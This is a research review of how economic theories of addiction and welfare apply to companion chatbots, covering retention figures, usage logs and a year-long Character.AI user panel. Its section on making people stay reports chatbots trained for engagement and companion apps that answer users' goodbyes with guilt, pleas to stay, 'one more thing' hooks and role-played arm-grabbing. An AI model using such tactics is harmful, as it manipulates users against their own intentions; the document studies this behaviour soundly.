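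A new user of a habit-forming product makes two mistakes of this kind. She underestimates how much past use will worsen her later evenings and how much she will want the product by then. Among high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Overconfidence about willpower probably explains some of this gap. Heavy smokers, who already knew what craving felt like, also underestimated their future smoking, but by less. Of these smokers, 68% expected to still be smoking, and 80% were smoking at least half a pack a day.

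Projection bias also matters when tastes fluctuate. Suppose a companion app is worth $0.50 to someone on an average evening and $2 on a lonely one. A year's subscription costs $240 but is worth about $183 to her. If she considers it on a lonely evening with an α of 0.4, she values each future evening at 0.6 × $0.50 + 0.4 × $2 = $1.10, or about $400 for the year, and she subscribes. On a good evening she would have turned it down. She can correct a mistaken refusal the next day but cannot easily undo a purchase, so these mistakes do not cancel out. A company that defines "active" as paying would count her as retained for twelve months because of how she felt on one evening.

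Users can make the reverse mistake when they quit, by underestimating how much they will want the app later. After a good weekend with friends, a user may delete the app because she can't imagine wanting it, then reinstall it on Wednesday. Loewenstein and colleagues describe patients treated for heroin addiction who chose between money and an extra dose of a maintenance drug, either of which they would receive five days later. Those who chose just before taking that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

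The bias can also make people use a product too little. If rapport with a chatbot takes a month to develop, a new user who assumes her tastes won't change will leave too early. Loewenstein and colleagues note that a free trial can correct this error.

The standard for judging welfare is relatively uncontroversial here. The person has one set of true tastes but forecasts them wrongly, so her welfare depends on how she will actually feel. Allcott and colleagues use a slightly different version, because people in their experiment could forecast their habits but still ignored them when choosing. If chatbot users are similar, telling them that the product is habit-forming may not change their behavior much.

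### When resisting also hurts

In the models so far, a user who resists an app is as well off as if it did not exist. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from the observation that people sometimes pay to remove an option they would not have chosen anyway. They give every option two values: u, which is how good it is by her considered judgement, and v, which is how tempting it is. The value of having a set of options is

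the highest u + v in the set − the highest v in the set

She chooses the option with the highest u + v. If another option is the most tempting, the formula subtracts the difference in temptation between the two to account for the effort of resisting.

Suppose going to bed has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while staying up with the chatbot has a u of 6.

| What she can do | What she does | How well off she is |
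|---|---|---|
| Only go to bed | Goes to bed | 10 |
| Go to bed or chat, with a temptation of 3 | Goes to bed | 7 |
| Go to bed or chat, with a temptation of 5 | Chats | 6 |

In the middle row, she never opens the app, but having it on her phone still leaves her 3 worse off. The company would record her as inactive. Retention figures don't measure this loss. Studies that compare users with non-users don't either, since some of the non-users are making an effort not to use the app.

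Deleting a companion app doesn't spare a user the effort of resisting it, because she can download it again in a minute. Someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant has a harder problem, because deleting it may also remove a tool she needs for work.

Gul and Pesendorfer model a person as having consistent preferences about which options to face, rather than as divided into a present self and a future self. They judge her welfare by those preferences. In their later paper on harmful addiction, from 2007, they reach the unusual conclusion that taxes on drugs make people worse off, while bans may make them better off. A tax leaves the drug available, so people have to keep resisting it and those who give in pay more, whereas an effective ban removes the temptation.

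### Notifications as cues

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicts' use is often a mistake, rather than the result of comparing options and giving in to temptation. In their model, a person is normally in a "cold" state, in which she chooses sensibly. Cues in her surroundings can put her into a "hot" state, in which she uses the substance whatever her preferences are. Past use makes her more sensitive to these cues. She understands this, so when she is cold she may make an effort to avoid them, as a drinker might take a different route home to avoid a bar.

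*A foundation for cue triggered behavior* defines cues as apparently irrelevant features of a situation that suddenly change what people do, and suggests that advertisers could use them. A push notification from a companion app often fits this definition. For example, when Replika told Claire Boine that it missed her, the message gave her no new reason to talk to it.

A small effect of this kind could greatly increase retention. Suppose a user has decided to stop, but the app sends her a notification each evening, and one time in ten she opens the app without thinking. She will then use it about three times a month, and the chance that she uses it at least once in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The company would almost certainly count her as a monthly active user, although every session was a mistake by her own standards.

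Some notifications are useful. A user may have asked for a nightly reminder because talking helps her sleep and she tends to forget. Following Bernheim and Rangel's approach, researchers could check how she sets her notifications in a calm moment. The sessions that follow notifications are probably part of her plan if she turned the notifications on herself, and probably not if she has tried to turn them off. A company could also switch off notifications for a random group of users and see how much their use falls, though part of a large fall would come from people who missed a reminder they wanted.

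This model gives a clear standard for welfare, which is what the person prefers in the cold state. It also implies that raising prices is a poor remedy. In the hot state, she isn't weighing costs, so a higher price takes more of her money without preventing the session. Reducing the cues she encounters would help her much more.

### Wanting without liking

In 1993, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that cues might have such power because repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems oversensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it. These systems produce wanting, while liking depends on other brain processes that do not become more sensitive in the same way. An addict can therefore want a drug more every year while enjoying it the same amount or less.

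Animal experiments support the separation between wanting and liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant brain areas will starve if left alone with food, but when researchers put sugar on their tongues, they still make the facial movements rats make when something tastes pleasant. The rats seem to like the sugar without wanting it.

Berridge and Aldridge connect this to economics by dividing the utility of a reward into four kinds.

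| Kind of utility | For an evening with a companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| Predicted | How much she expects to enjoy it |
| Decision | How strongly she is drawn to open the app |
| Experienced | How much she enjoys it at the time |
| Remembered | How good it seems to have been afterwards |

Revealed preference assumes that a user's predicted, decision, experienced and remembered utility all agree, so that we can infer her enjoyment from her choice. Berridge and Aldridge argue that a cue can raise decision utility without raising the other three. She might then open the app even though she correctly expects a dull conversation and remembers that the last one was dull. Projection bias can't explain this because her forecast was correct, and better information would not help her.

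It is uncertain how far the theory applies to chatbots. Addictive drugs act on dopamine systems chemically and much more strongly than conversation does, and researchers still disagree about whether gambling or games can cause the same lasting changes. But the distinction between wanting and liking doesn't depend on what happens in the brain. Researchers can ask users about both, as Kirk and colleagues have done, and check whether the gap between the two grows over months of use.

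### Whose preferences count

The woman in the opening example plans on Sunday to use the product for twenty minutes, but on Monday night she wants ninety. An economist who says she uses it too much has to give her Sunday preference priority over her Monday one.

Gruber and Köszegi judge welfare by the planner's preferences, setting β to 1, because a smoker would use these preferences if she voted today on a tax that starts tomorrow. They estimate that each pack costs a smoker about $30 in lost life. Under the rational addiction model, the government has no reason to tax this cost. With a modest present bias (a β of 0.9 from one month to the next), they find that the tax should be at least a dollar a pack higher than under that model.

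They also argue that a small tax would benefit both the planner and the woman on Monday night, which partly avoids the dispute. The last minute of Monday's conversation is barely worth having even to her, so she loses almost nothing by giving it up. In return, she uses the app less on many later evenings, which she also wants because those evenings are in her future. The same argument works for a small delay before an app opens. With a strict time limit or a ban, she could lose a lot on Monday night, and then one has to decide whose judgement matters more.

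The main reason to doubt the planner is projection bias. On Sunday, she may underestimate how lonely she will feel on Monday. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study that asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. If we always preferred the plans people make in advance, we would hold many patients to a refusal they no longer agree with.

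Present bias is a reason to trust Sunday's plan, while projection bias is a reason to trust Monday's choice. A researcher could try to find out which bias she has by asking her on a lonely Monday night how long she wants to chat the following Monday. She now knows how Monday nights feel, but next week's conversation is not an immediate temptation. If she still says twenty minutes, loneliness she failed to foresee is unlikely to be the explanation, and the case for a self-control problem is much stronger. If she says ninety, the Sunday plan was probably the mistake.

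Some economists prefer not to overrule people's choices. If researchers or regulators can declare that a person's behaviour does not reflect her real preferences, they can easily condemn any way of life that seems strange, and many people find it strange to confide in a chatbot. This is a good reason to demand specific evidence of a mistake, such as a plan she keeps making and breaking, and to prefer remedies she controls, such as a time limit she sets herself. But accepting every choice at face value is also a judgement about welfare, because it favours what she wants when she picks up the phone over what she wanted when she made her plans.

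### Two users with the same log

A small version of Allcott and colleagues' model shows why usage records cannot settle any of this. Suppose a user's daily minutes are

x = a + g + 0.5s

where a is the use that reflects her considered view of the product's value, g is the extra use caused by temptation, and s is her habit stock. Each period lasts a few weeks, and next period's stock is 0.5 × (s + x). For simplicity, she pays no attention to how today's use will affect her later.

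User A has an a of 30 and no temptation (g = 0). User B has an a of 15 and a g of 15. Use is steady when the stock equals daily minutes, so x = a + g + 0.5x, which gives x = 2(a + g). Both users settle at 60 minutes a day. If they started on the same day, their logs would match from the first session onwards.

Suppose a researcher pays both women to cut down to 20 minutes a day for one period. In a separate test, the researcher permanently removes temptation, perhaps with a time limit that each woman sets in advance and cannot override.

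| | Before | During the first period | Next period | Period after that | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, paid to cut down for one period | 60 | 20 | 50 | 52.5 | 60 |
| B, paid to cut down for one period | 60 | 20 | 50 | 52.5 | 60 |
| A, temptation removed | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B, temptation removed | 60 | 45 | 41.3 | 38.4 | 30 |

After the payments end, both women use the product less for a while, because the cut has reduced their habit stock from 60 to 40. Lasting effects of a temporary payment are therefore evidence of a habit, but they don't show whether use is harmful, since A and B respond identically. A charge per minute would also reduce their use by the same amount.

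A and B behave differently only when temptation is removed. A's use stays the same, while B's drops to 45 minutes at once and keeps falling as her habit fades, until the full effect is twice the immediate one. In Allcott and colleagues' estimates for social media, habit likewise doubles the effect of temptation, from about 24 minutes a day to 48, so a short trial of a time limit could miss half of the effect.

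In the model, when a user's stock is 60, the nth minute of the day is really worth a + 30 − n points to her. All of A's 60 minutes are worth having, for a total of 1,800 points. B's first 45 minutes are worth about 1,013 points, and the last 15 reduce that by about 113. B still gains about 900 points from today's session, though she would be better off ending it after 45 minutes.

If the researcher asked A and B how much they would need to be paid to skip a session, B's answer would depend on the timing of the question. In the moment, both would want the equivalent of 1,800 points, because temptation makes B's hour look as valuable as A's. A week ahead, A would still want 1,800, but B would accept 900 if she foresaw that she would stay for the full hour.

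Even if A felt no temptation, we could not conclude that she is better off for having started, because the habit stock may also help or harm her directly. Allcott and colleagues include this effect in their model but could not estimate it, so they say they cannot give a full account of welfare. A ignores the future, so the effect does not influence her choices. If each unit of stock took more than 30 points off her day, she would be worse off than if she had never downloaded the app, even without a self-control problem.

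The opposite case is also possible. Suppose a third user, C, forms no habit but uses the app for 60 minutes a day, 30 because she values it and 30 because of temptation. If a researcher temporarily paid her to cut down, she would go straight back to 60 minutes when the payments stopped, and she would appear to have no addiction. Yet a time limit would halve her use. Habit and self-control problems are separate, so a researcher has to measure habit by temporarily changing use and seeing what persists, and self-control problems by comparing what people do with what they would choose in advance.

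## Retention curves and usage records from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots know which users return and when, but they rarely publish this data. Most public retention figures come from firms that sell app data or invest in app makers. These firms count returning users in different ways, and most of their figures concern assistants rather than companion chatbots.

### Assistants and AI subscriptions

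*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) gives the clearest long-run retention figures for assistants, using data from Yipit, a company that sells estimates of consumer behaviour. Moore and Moore wrote the report for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The firm led a $150 million funding round for Character.AI in 2023, according to Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile for investors. The report's headline figures cover only desktop use, so someone who moved from a laptop to the phone app would count as lost. Moore and Moore do not say how they defined an active user, or whether a subscriber who went back to the free version counted as retained.

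RevenueCat, which sells software for managing app subscriptions, uses a much stricter definition of retention. It tracked more than 50 million paid subscriptions to 3,519 AI apps for a year. A monthly subscription counts as retained only if the customer renewed it all 12 times, and a customer who switched to an annual plan counts as having left. The apps range from fitness coaches to video editors, and many people subscribe to get one headshot and then have no reason to return.

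The best public cohort data from a company's own records come from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to hundreds of AI models. Its study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), *State of AI* (2026), groups accounts by the month they first used a model. It highlights two groups that started around a model's launch and kept about 40% of their users five months later, while most other groups shrank much faster. Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, an Andreessen Horowitz essay on the same charts, puts retention in one of the two groups at almost 35%.

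| Users | Share retained | Who counts as retained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, desktop | 50% at month 12 | Active desktop users | Moore and Moore, December 2025 |
| Gemini, desktop | 25% at month 12 | Active desktop users | Moore and Moore, December 2025 |
| ChatGPT, paying | 68% at month 12 | Not defined | Moore and Moore, December 2025 |
| Gemini, paying | 57% at month 12 | Not defined | Moore and Moore, December 2025 |
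| AI apps, monthly plans | 6.1% after a year | Renewed 12 times on the same plan | RevenueCat, subscriptions begun July 2024 to June 2025 |
| AI apps, annual plans | 21.1% after a year | Renewed once on the same plan | RevenueCat, subscriptions begun July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, best groups on OpenRouter | About 40% at month 5 | Active again, even after a gap | *State of AI*, groups from May and June 2025 |

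For comparison, apps without AI keep 9.5% of monthly subscriptions and 30.7% of annual ones. Annual subscribers decide only once a year whether to renew and may forget to cancel, so a higher retention rate for annual plans is weak evidence of how much people use the app.

OpenRouter's retention curves track accounts, and an account often belongs to a developer whose app serves many people. If a companion app switched to a different model, the old model would lose an account even though none of the app's users had left. Role-play makes up about 52% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers send through open models (those that anyone can download and run), but the retention curves mostly don't show whether the people doing the role-playing keep using their apps.

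*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which also draws on OpenRouter data, defines retention generously. An account counts as retained in a given week if it is active in that week or in any later week within twelve weeks. Someone who used a model only in weeks 1 and 11 would therefore count as retained in all nine weeks between.

More recent figures measure monthly churn instead. The May edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from Apptopia, which sells app data to investors, reports that half of low-frequency users of AI apps stop using them altogether in any given month, while almost no high-frequency users do. The January edition reports a higher rate for Claude's heaviest users, 20% of whom left within 30 days in December 2025, down from 38% in June, but it counts everyone who left Claude, including those who switched to another AI app. Moving from Replika to ChatGPT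 might change very little for someone who depends on AI for company, but Replika would record a lost user.

### Companion apps

The public figures for companion apps are much weaker. Kapex's *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps*, a vendor's blog post, puts retention at 40–50% after one day for well-built apps and 5–15% after 30 days for the category. It attributes the 30-day range to analyses of data from Sensor Tower, data.ai and others, but doesn't identify those analyses clearly enough for readers to check them. Moore and Moore put 30-day retention for the top consumer apps above 30%. If Kapex's figures are roughly right, most people who try a companion app drop it unusually fast.

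Total use can grow even when many new users leave early. The trade site DatingNews, citing the app-data seller Sensor Tower, reports that Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025, and gives a figure of 705 million for 2026. It also reports that companion apps keep fewer of their new users than dating apps do. Total use could be growing because new users keep arriving, because a small core is chatting for longer, or both.

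Estimates of how long people spend on Character.AI differ by a factor of eight. Sacra gives an average of 75 minutes a day in early 2024. FoxData's *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama Market*, from another seller of app data, gives 8 to 9 minutes in April 2026. Use may have fallen since 2024, but the averages may also cover different people. If one in eight of an app's monthly users opens it on a given day and stays for 72 minutes, the average is 72 minutes per person who opened the app but 9 minutes per monthly user. A company would naturally prefer to give advertisers the higher figure. Data sellers also estimate use from samples of devices, and may miss people who chat through a website.

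The term "retention" can mislead because it can refer to staying in a study rather than continuing to use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, reports a retention rate of 37.1%, but this is the share of participants who answered the second survey, including some who had stopped using chatbots.

### Two explanations for one curve

Most of these curves fall steeply and then flatten, which can happen simply because the users most likely to leave go first. Suppose 60% of an app's new users each have a 50% chance of leaving in any month and the other 40% each have a 2% chance. These chances stay constant, and users who leave never return.

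| Months since joining | Still active | Left during the latest month | Share of remaining users with a 2% chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 57% |
| 2 | 53% | 23% | 72% |
| 3 | 45% | 15% | 83% |
| 12 | 31% | 2% | Almost 100% |

Suppose instead that all the users are alike and the app is habit-forming. Each has a 31% chance of leaving in the first month, 23% in the second and 15% in the third, because each month of use makes another more likely. Retention is again 69%, 53% and 45%. If the chance of leaving kept falling in the same way, the two curves would match in every month, including month 12. A longer curve would therefore not help us tell the two cases apart, and even if we could show that users had formed a habit, it might be a good one.

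Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) argue in *Retention Is All You Need*, another Andreessen Horowitz article, that most "AI tourists" leave within three months, so companies should divide revenue retention at month 12 by revenue retention at month 3. This is a sensible way to forecast income. But if everyone in the example paid the same price, the ratio would be about 70% in both populations, so it can't show whether the people who stayed were well suited to the product from the start or became attached to it.

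Real figures fit both stories. At the AI apps with the lowest retention, RevenueCat found that only 30.2% of monthly subscribers renewed the first time, but by the third month the renewal rate was 68.5%. On the companion app Chai, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, found that retention roughly follows

retention on day k = retention on day 1 × k^β

where β is negative. With a first-day retention of 45% and a β of −0.5, retention would be 8% on day 30 and 2% after a year. (These values are only an illustration, because Chai Research, the app's owner, published comparisons between versions of its chatbot rather than actual levels.) A population of people who each have a fixed chance of leaving can produce almost exactly this curve if some people's chances are much lower than others'. So can a population of identical people whose habits strengthen each day.

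Apptopia's figures suggest that real users move between levels of use rather than belonging to two fixed groups. About 17% of medium-frequency users become high-frequency users in any month, and only 68% of high-frequency users stay at that level. Some of this movement must be chance, such as a busy month at work, and some could be habit.

People who leave and return provide a partial test. In the sorting population, nearly everyone who leaves in the first month has a 50% chance of leaving in any given month. If these people rejoined, about 49% would leave again within a month, and 48% of the rest would leave the month after. In the habit population, a returning user whose habit had faded would have a 31% chance of leaving in the first month back and a 23% chance in the second. The test is imperfect because people don't return at random. Someone who comes back after a breakup may be far keener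 on the app than she was the first time.

### Following the same people

Researchers with access to accounts can track individual users rather than totals. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of research by its own economists and David Deming of Harvard, reports that groups of users who joined at the same time become more active over time. OpenAI attributes this to better models and to people discovering new uses. The increase is evidence of deepening use only if the average counts users who left as zero. Otherwise, the average would rise as light users left, even if nobody chatted more. The study mostly concerns practical use. About 11% of usage is what OpenAI calls "expressing", which includes personal reflection and play.

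*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing dependence. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the study together, so the company was studying its own product, but it also had records that outsiders cannot get. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversations. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", meaning anyone who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day during the study.

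In November 2024, the researchers surveyed both groups and linked the 4,076 responses to the respondents' accounts. They also had a language model label conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name, so that no person read the text. Power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. But power users' conversations showed more emotional signs, more than twice as many in some categories.

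Most power users were not using ChatGPT for emotional purposes. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, the majority triggered most of the labels rarely or never. The top tenth of users for each label triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. A retention curve would count a man who practises Spanish for an hour a day the same as a woman who spends that hour talking about her divorce. It would also hide a change in the small group of emotional users if everyone else stayed the same.

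The researchers had survey answers and enough English conversations from about 400 people to compare the two. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations. This suggests that a company could find many of its emotionally attached users without surveying them.

Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over three months, fitting a straight line to the daily share of each person's conversations that showed a given emotional sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users had lines that rose. If heavy use usually led to growing emotional reliance, we would expect more lines to rise. But people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and a calmer period would probably have followed anyway. The analysis also left out anyone with fewer than 14 days of use, roughly half of the group. Phang and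 colleagues say they could not tell whether a rise came from the chatbot's behaviour or from events in the person's life. They surveyed these users only once, so the records don't show whether anyone's wellbeing changed.

### Late nights, goodbyes and returns

A company's records also contain the time of every session, which can help identify users who are losing sleep. Changes in a person's own pattern are more informative than a count of sessions after midnight, since a nurse who finishes her shift at midnight may routinely chat until two. If a user who normally stops at eleven begins chatting until two on nights before work, she is probably losing sleep. But the log can't show what she would have done without the chatbot. She may have been sleeping badly since her divorce, and the chatbot may be the reason she gets to sleep at two rather than four.

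Failed attempts to quit would be better evidence of a self-control problem, and several kinds appear in logs. A user may cancel a subscription and resume it within days, delete her account and create another, or set a time limit and override it. One return is weak evidence, since she may have misjudged how much she would want the app, but that explanation is less plausible if she deletes her account six times in a year.

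Many returns are probably harmless. Apptopia found that about a quarter of people who have stopped using AI apps start again in any given month, mostly at a low level, which looks more like occasional need than relapse. *State of AI* describes a "boomerang effect" among users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, where activity in some groups rose again after two or three months. The study suggests that these users had tried other models and found DeepSeek's better. That may be true of programmers, but role-play and casual conversation often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use on OpenRouter, and people who tried to give up role-play but resumed two months later would produce the same rise.

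Conversations also record smaller attempts to leave, because people often say goodbye to chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched existing conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The share was higher in longer conversations, passing half in some of the longest. A company could use the same search to measure how often people stay after saying they are leaving, and for how long. The measure would miss everyone who closes the app without saying goodbye, and it would include some people who stayed only because they remembered something they wanted to say.

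### An addiction model fitted to logs

If logs contain so much detail, it might seem possible to fit an economic model of addiction to them directly. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, tried this with records from two short-video platforms, one of which covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million video views. Their equation is

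preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is a measure of time spent on the current video and T is the stock of earlier viewing. The first two terms allow each extra minute to add less than the one before. The last is the effect of the stock, and a positive w means that earlier viewing makes current viewing more attractive, as in Becker and Murphy's model. Xu and colleagues found a positive w on both platforms and describe this as addiction. They estimate that it lasts 6.7 minutes on one platform and 4.9 on the other before fatigue sets in.

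These results don't show addiction in the sense that matters here. The stock resets to zero after a viewer has been away for an hour, and it fades so quickly that nearly all of it comes from one or two videos, so it can't capture a habit that builds over weeks. The "preference" on the left side of the equation is the predicted chance of clicking plus the share of the video watched, so viewing time appears on both sides. This preference score would also be high for someone who watched every video to the end and regretted it.

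Sorting also happens within an evening. Bored viewers stop after three videos, so the people still watching at the twentieth tend to be those who are enjoying themselves or have nothing else to do. Earlier viewing would then predict keener viewing later, even if it had no effect. A similar problem made milk look addictive. A model of chatbot use would need a stock of past use that carries over from day to day, an outside event that changed people's use, and a measure of how they felt afterwards.

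Xu and colleagues simulated users with their model and predicted that showing people a wider variety of videos would reduce the addictive pattern. They also note that companies could use the same model to keep adults watching over the long term by preventing them from reaching the point where they tire.

### Making people stay

A company can raise retention by changing what its chatbot says. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this. The company trained a second model on millions of conversations to predict which replies would keep a user talking. For each turn, the chatbot wrote several possible replies and the second model chose which one to send. In randomised tests with at least 10,000 new users in each group, the best version lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention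 by more than 30%. The retention figure is a relative increase, so 10% retention would become about 13%.

Users were randomly assigned a version, so sorting can't explain this result. The new replies caused more people to return. Retention may well have risen because the replies were better. But Chai Research measured only engagement, through conversation length, ratings and return visits, so it would have recorded the same success if the chatbot had become harder to leave.

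The training method gives some reason to worry about this. In its simplest form, it labelled a reply as engaging if the user answered it and as not engaging if the conversation ended there. If a user says she is going to bed and the chatbot wishes her good night, she probably won't answer, so the reply is labelled as not engaging. If it says "Before you go, there's something I need to tell you", she probably will. A system trained this way could learn to delay goodbyes even if nobody intended it to manipulate users.

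De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then say farewell, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Share of replies to a goodbye that were manipulative |
|---|---|
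| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% excluding Flourish, a public benefit corporation focused on mental health. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user and role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, despite its early training method. The audit shows how the apps behaved by default with new users, but not whether anyone at the companies intended this behavior.

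To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, then choose a farewell to send. The companion answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies adapted from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know that they would be paid extra for staying.

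| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

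The chatbot's promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of these participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

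A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the promise of one more thing. After a 15-minute chat, curiosity was 68 on a 100-point scale with the promise and 52 with a plain goodbye, while enjoyment was about 57 with either. The promise worked just as well after a five-minute chat, so the chatbot did not need to build a relationship first. This is a small laboratory example of wanting without liking. A usage log would record the extra minutes as greater engagement, without showing that people did not expect to enjoy them more.

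These were single conversations between paid participants and an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers had told the participants when to say goodbye. Staying an extra minute one evening is also very different from using an app for an extra month. Some of the tactics might lower retention. In a further study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine receiving one of the replies and rate how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea to stay and 74 after the arm-grabbing. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A company that tested all of these replies and kept whichever produced the most use would probably drop the plea and the arm-grabbing and keep the promise of one more thing.

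## Surveys and year-long panels of users

Usage records show when people return to a chatbot but not how the rest of their lives are going, so researchers have to ask them, preferably more than once. Several teams have now surveyed the same people about a year apart. They tend to find that people who use chatbots more for company are slightly worse off than others, but it is much harder to tell whether the chatbots are the reason.

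### A year with Character.AI users

The panel in *Living with AI Companions* comes closest to addressing retention. Yutong Zhang and colleagues recruited 1,182 American users of Character.AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. About 12 months later, 439 answered a second survey, and 108 of those said they had stopped using the app.

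After a year, 331 of the 439 (75%) were still active, far more than public figures for companion apps suggest. Who was in the sample probably explains most of the difference. Half of the participants had already used Character.AI for over a year when the study began, and people who had tried it once and deleted it could not take part. The paper describes the other 108 in some places as having left Character.AI and in others as having given up chatbots, so some of them may only have switched to another AI.

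The researchers measured engagement by intensity, companionship use, and self-disclosure, meaning how readily people told the characters personal things. The intensity measure combined answers to seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, whether chatting was part of their routine, and whether they would be sorry to lose it.

Only intensity predicted who would stay. Its odds ratio was 1.95, so a user one standard deviation above average in intensity had nearly twice the odds of continuing. If an average user had a 75% chance of continuing (odds of three to one), this user would have an 85% chance (almost six to one). The researchers could not distinguish the odds ratios for companionship use (1.03) and self-disclosure (0.85) from 1, which would mean no difference.

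This study found no evidence that people who came for company were more likely to stay than people who came for something else. Intensity alone doesn't distinguish benefit from dependence, since people can also be sorry to lose a bad habit. The analysis of who stayed also leaves out wellbeing at the first survey, so it can't show whether happier or unhappier users tended to leave.

Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described the characters as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217 over the year. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start reported more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later. This could reflect a habit that builds over time or a lasting difference in how inclined people are to treat a chatbot as company. Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

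### Chatting, seeing people and feeling worse

Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with six questions from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving. At the second survey, more intensive users had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for wellbeing a year earlier. A user one standard deviation higher in intensity at the first survey was 0.42 standard deviations higher at the second, and each standard deviation at the second survey went with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower. Multiplying these gives what statisticians call an indirect effect:

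0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The indirect effect was −0.02 for self-disclosure. For companionship use, it was also −0.02 when the researchers judged that use from people's own descriptions. When they used people's answers about their purposes instead, the effect for companionship use was −0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero.

More intensive users also spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). These associations give another indirect effect of about −0.02. Once the researchers accounted for time with others, the remaining link between chatting and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. This pattern would appear if chatting displaced time with other people.

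These effects are tiny. One standard deviation of the wellbeing score is roughly 1.3 points on a 1-to-7 scale, so 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.04 points. Raising one of the six answers by one step would change the score by four times as much. The app could still have badly harmed a few people, even with an average effect this small.

The study may also have started too late to find a larger effect. If Character.AI helped or harmed people in their first year of use, their wellbeing at the first survey already reflected that effect, and the researchers' adjustment would remove it. The panel therefore can't show whether starting was a good idea, because for half of the participants it measures what changed after at least a year of use.

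A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about time with other people only at the second survey, together with wellbeing and current use, so the order of events is unclear. A user whose marriage had recently ended might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more, even if the chatbot caused none of this. Use at the first survey is the only measure of chatting that clearly came before the outcome, and it had no significant direct link to later wellbeing.

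The researchers checked how much timing mattered by simulating people's use at points between the surveys. The link with lower wellbeing never disappeared, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the first survey. We would expect this if chatting lowers wellbeing only around the time people do it, or if people chat more when they already feel low.

### The people who left, and the people who vanished

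The researchers gave the 108 people who had stopped a score of zero on all three measures of engagement. These scores did not create the link between intensity and lower wellbeing, which grew from −0.08 to −0.12 when these people were removed. The links for the other measures grew too. If quitting had made people much happier, including a group with no use and high wellbeing would have strengthened the link. This is only a hint that quitting did not have such an effect, because people may have quit for reasons that also affected their wellbeing.

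Another 743 people, 63% of the original group, did not answer the second survey. Most had left Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. Happier people and heavier users were both less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people at the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second. Because those who returned had been less happy from the start, the difference between these averages does not show that a year of Character.AI lowered life satisfaction.

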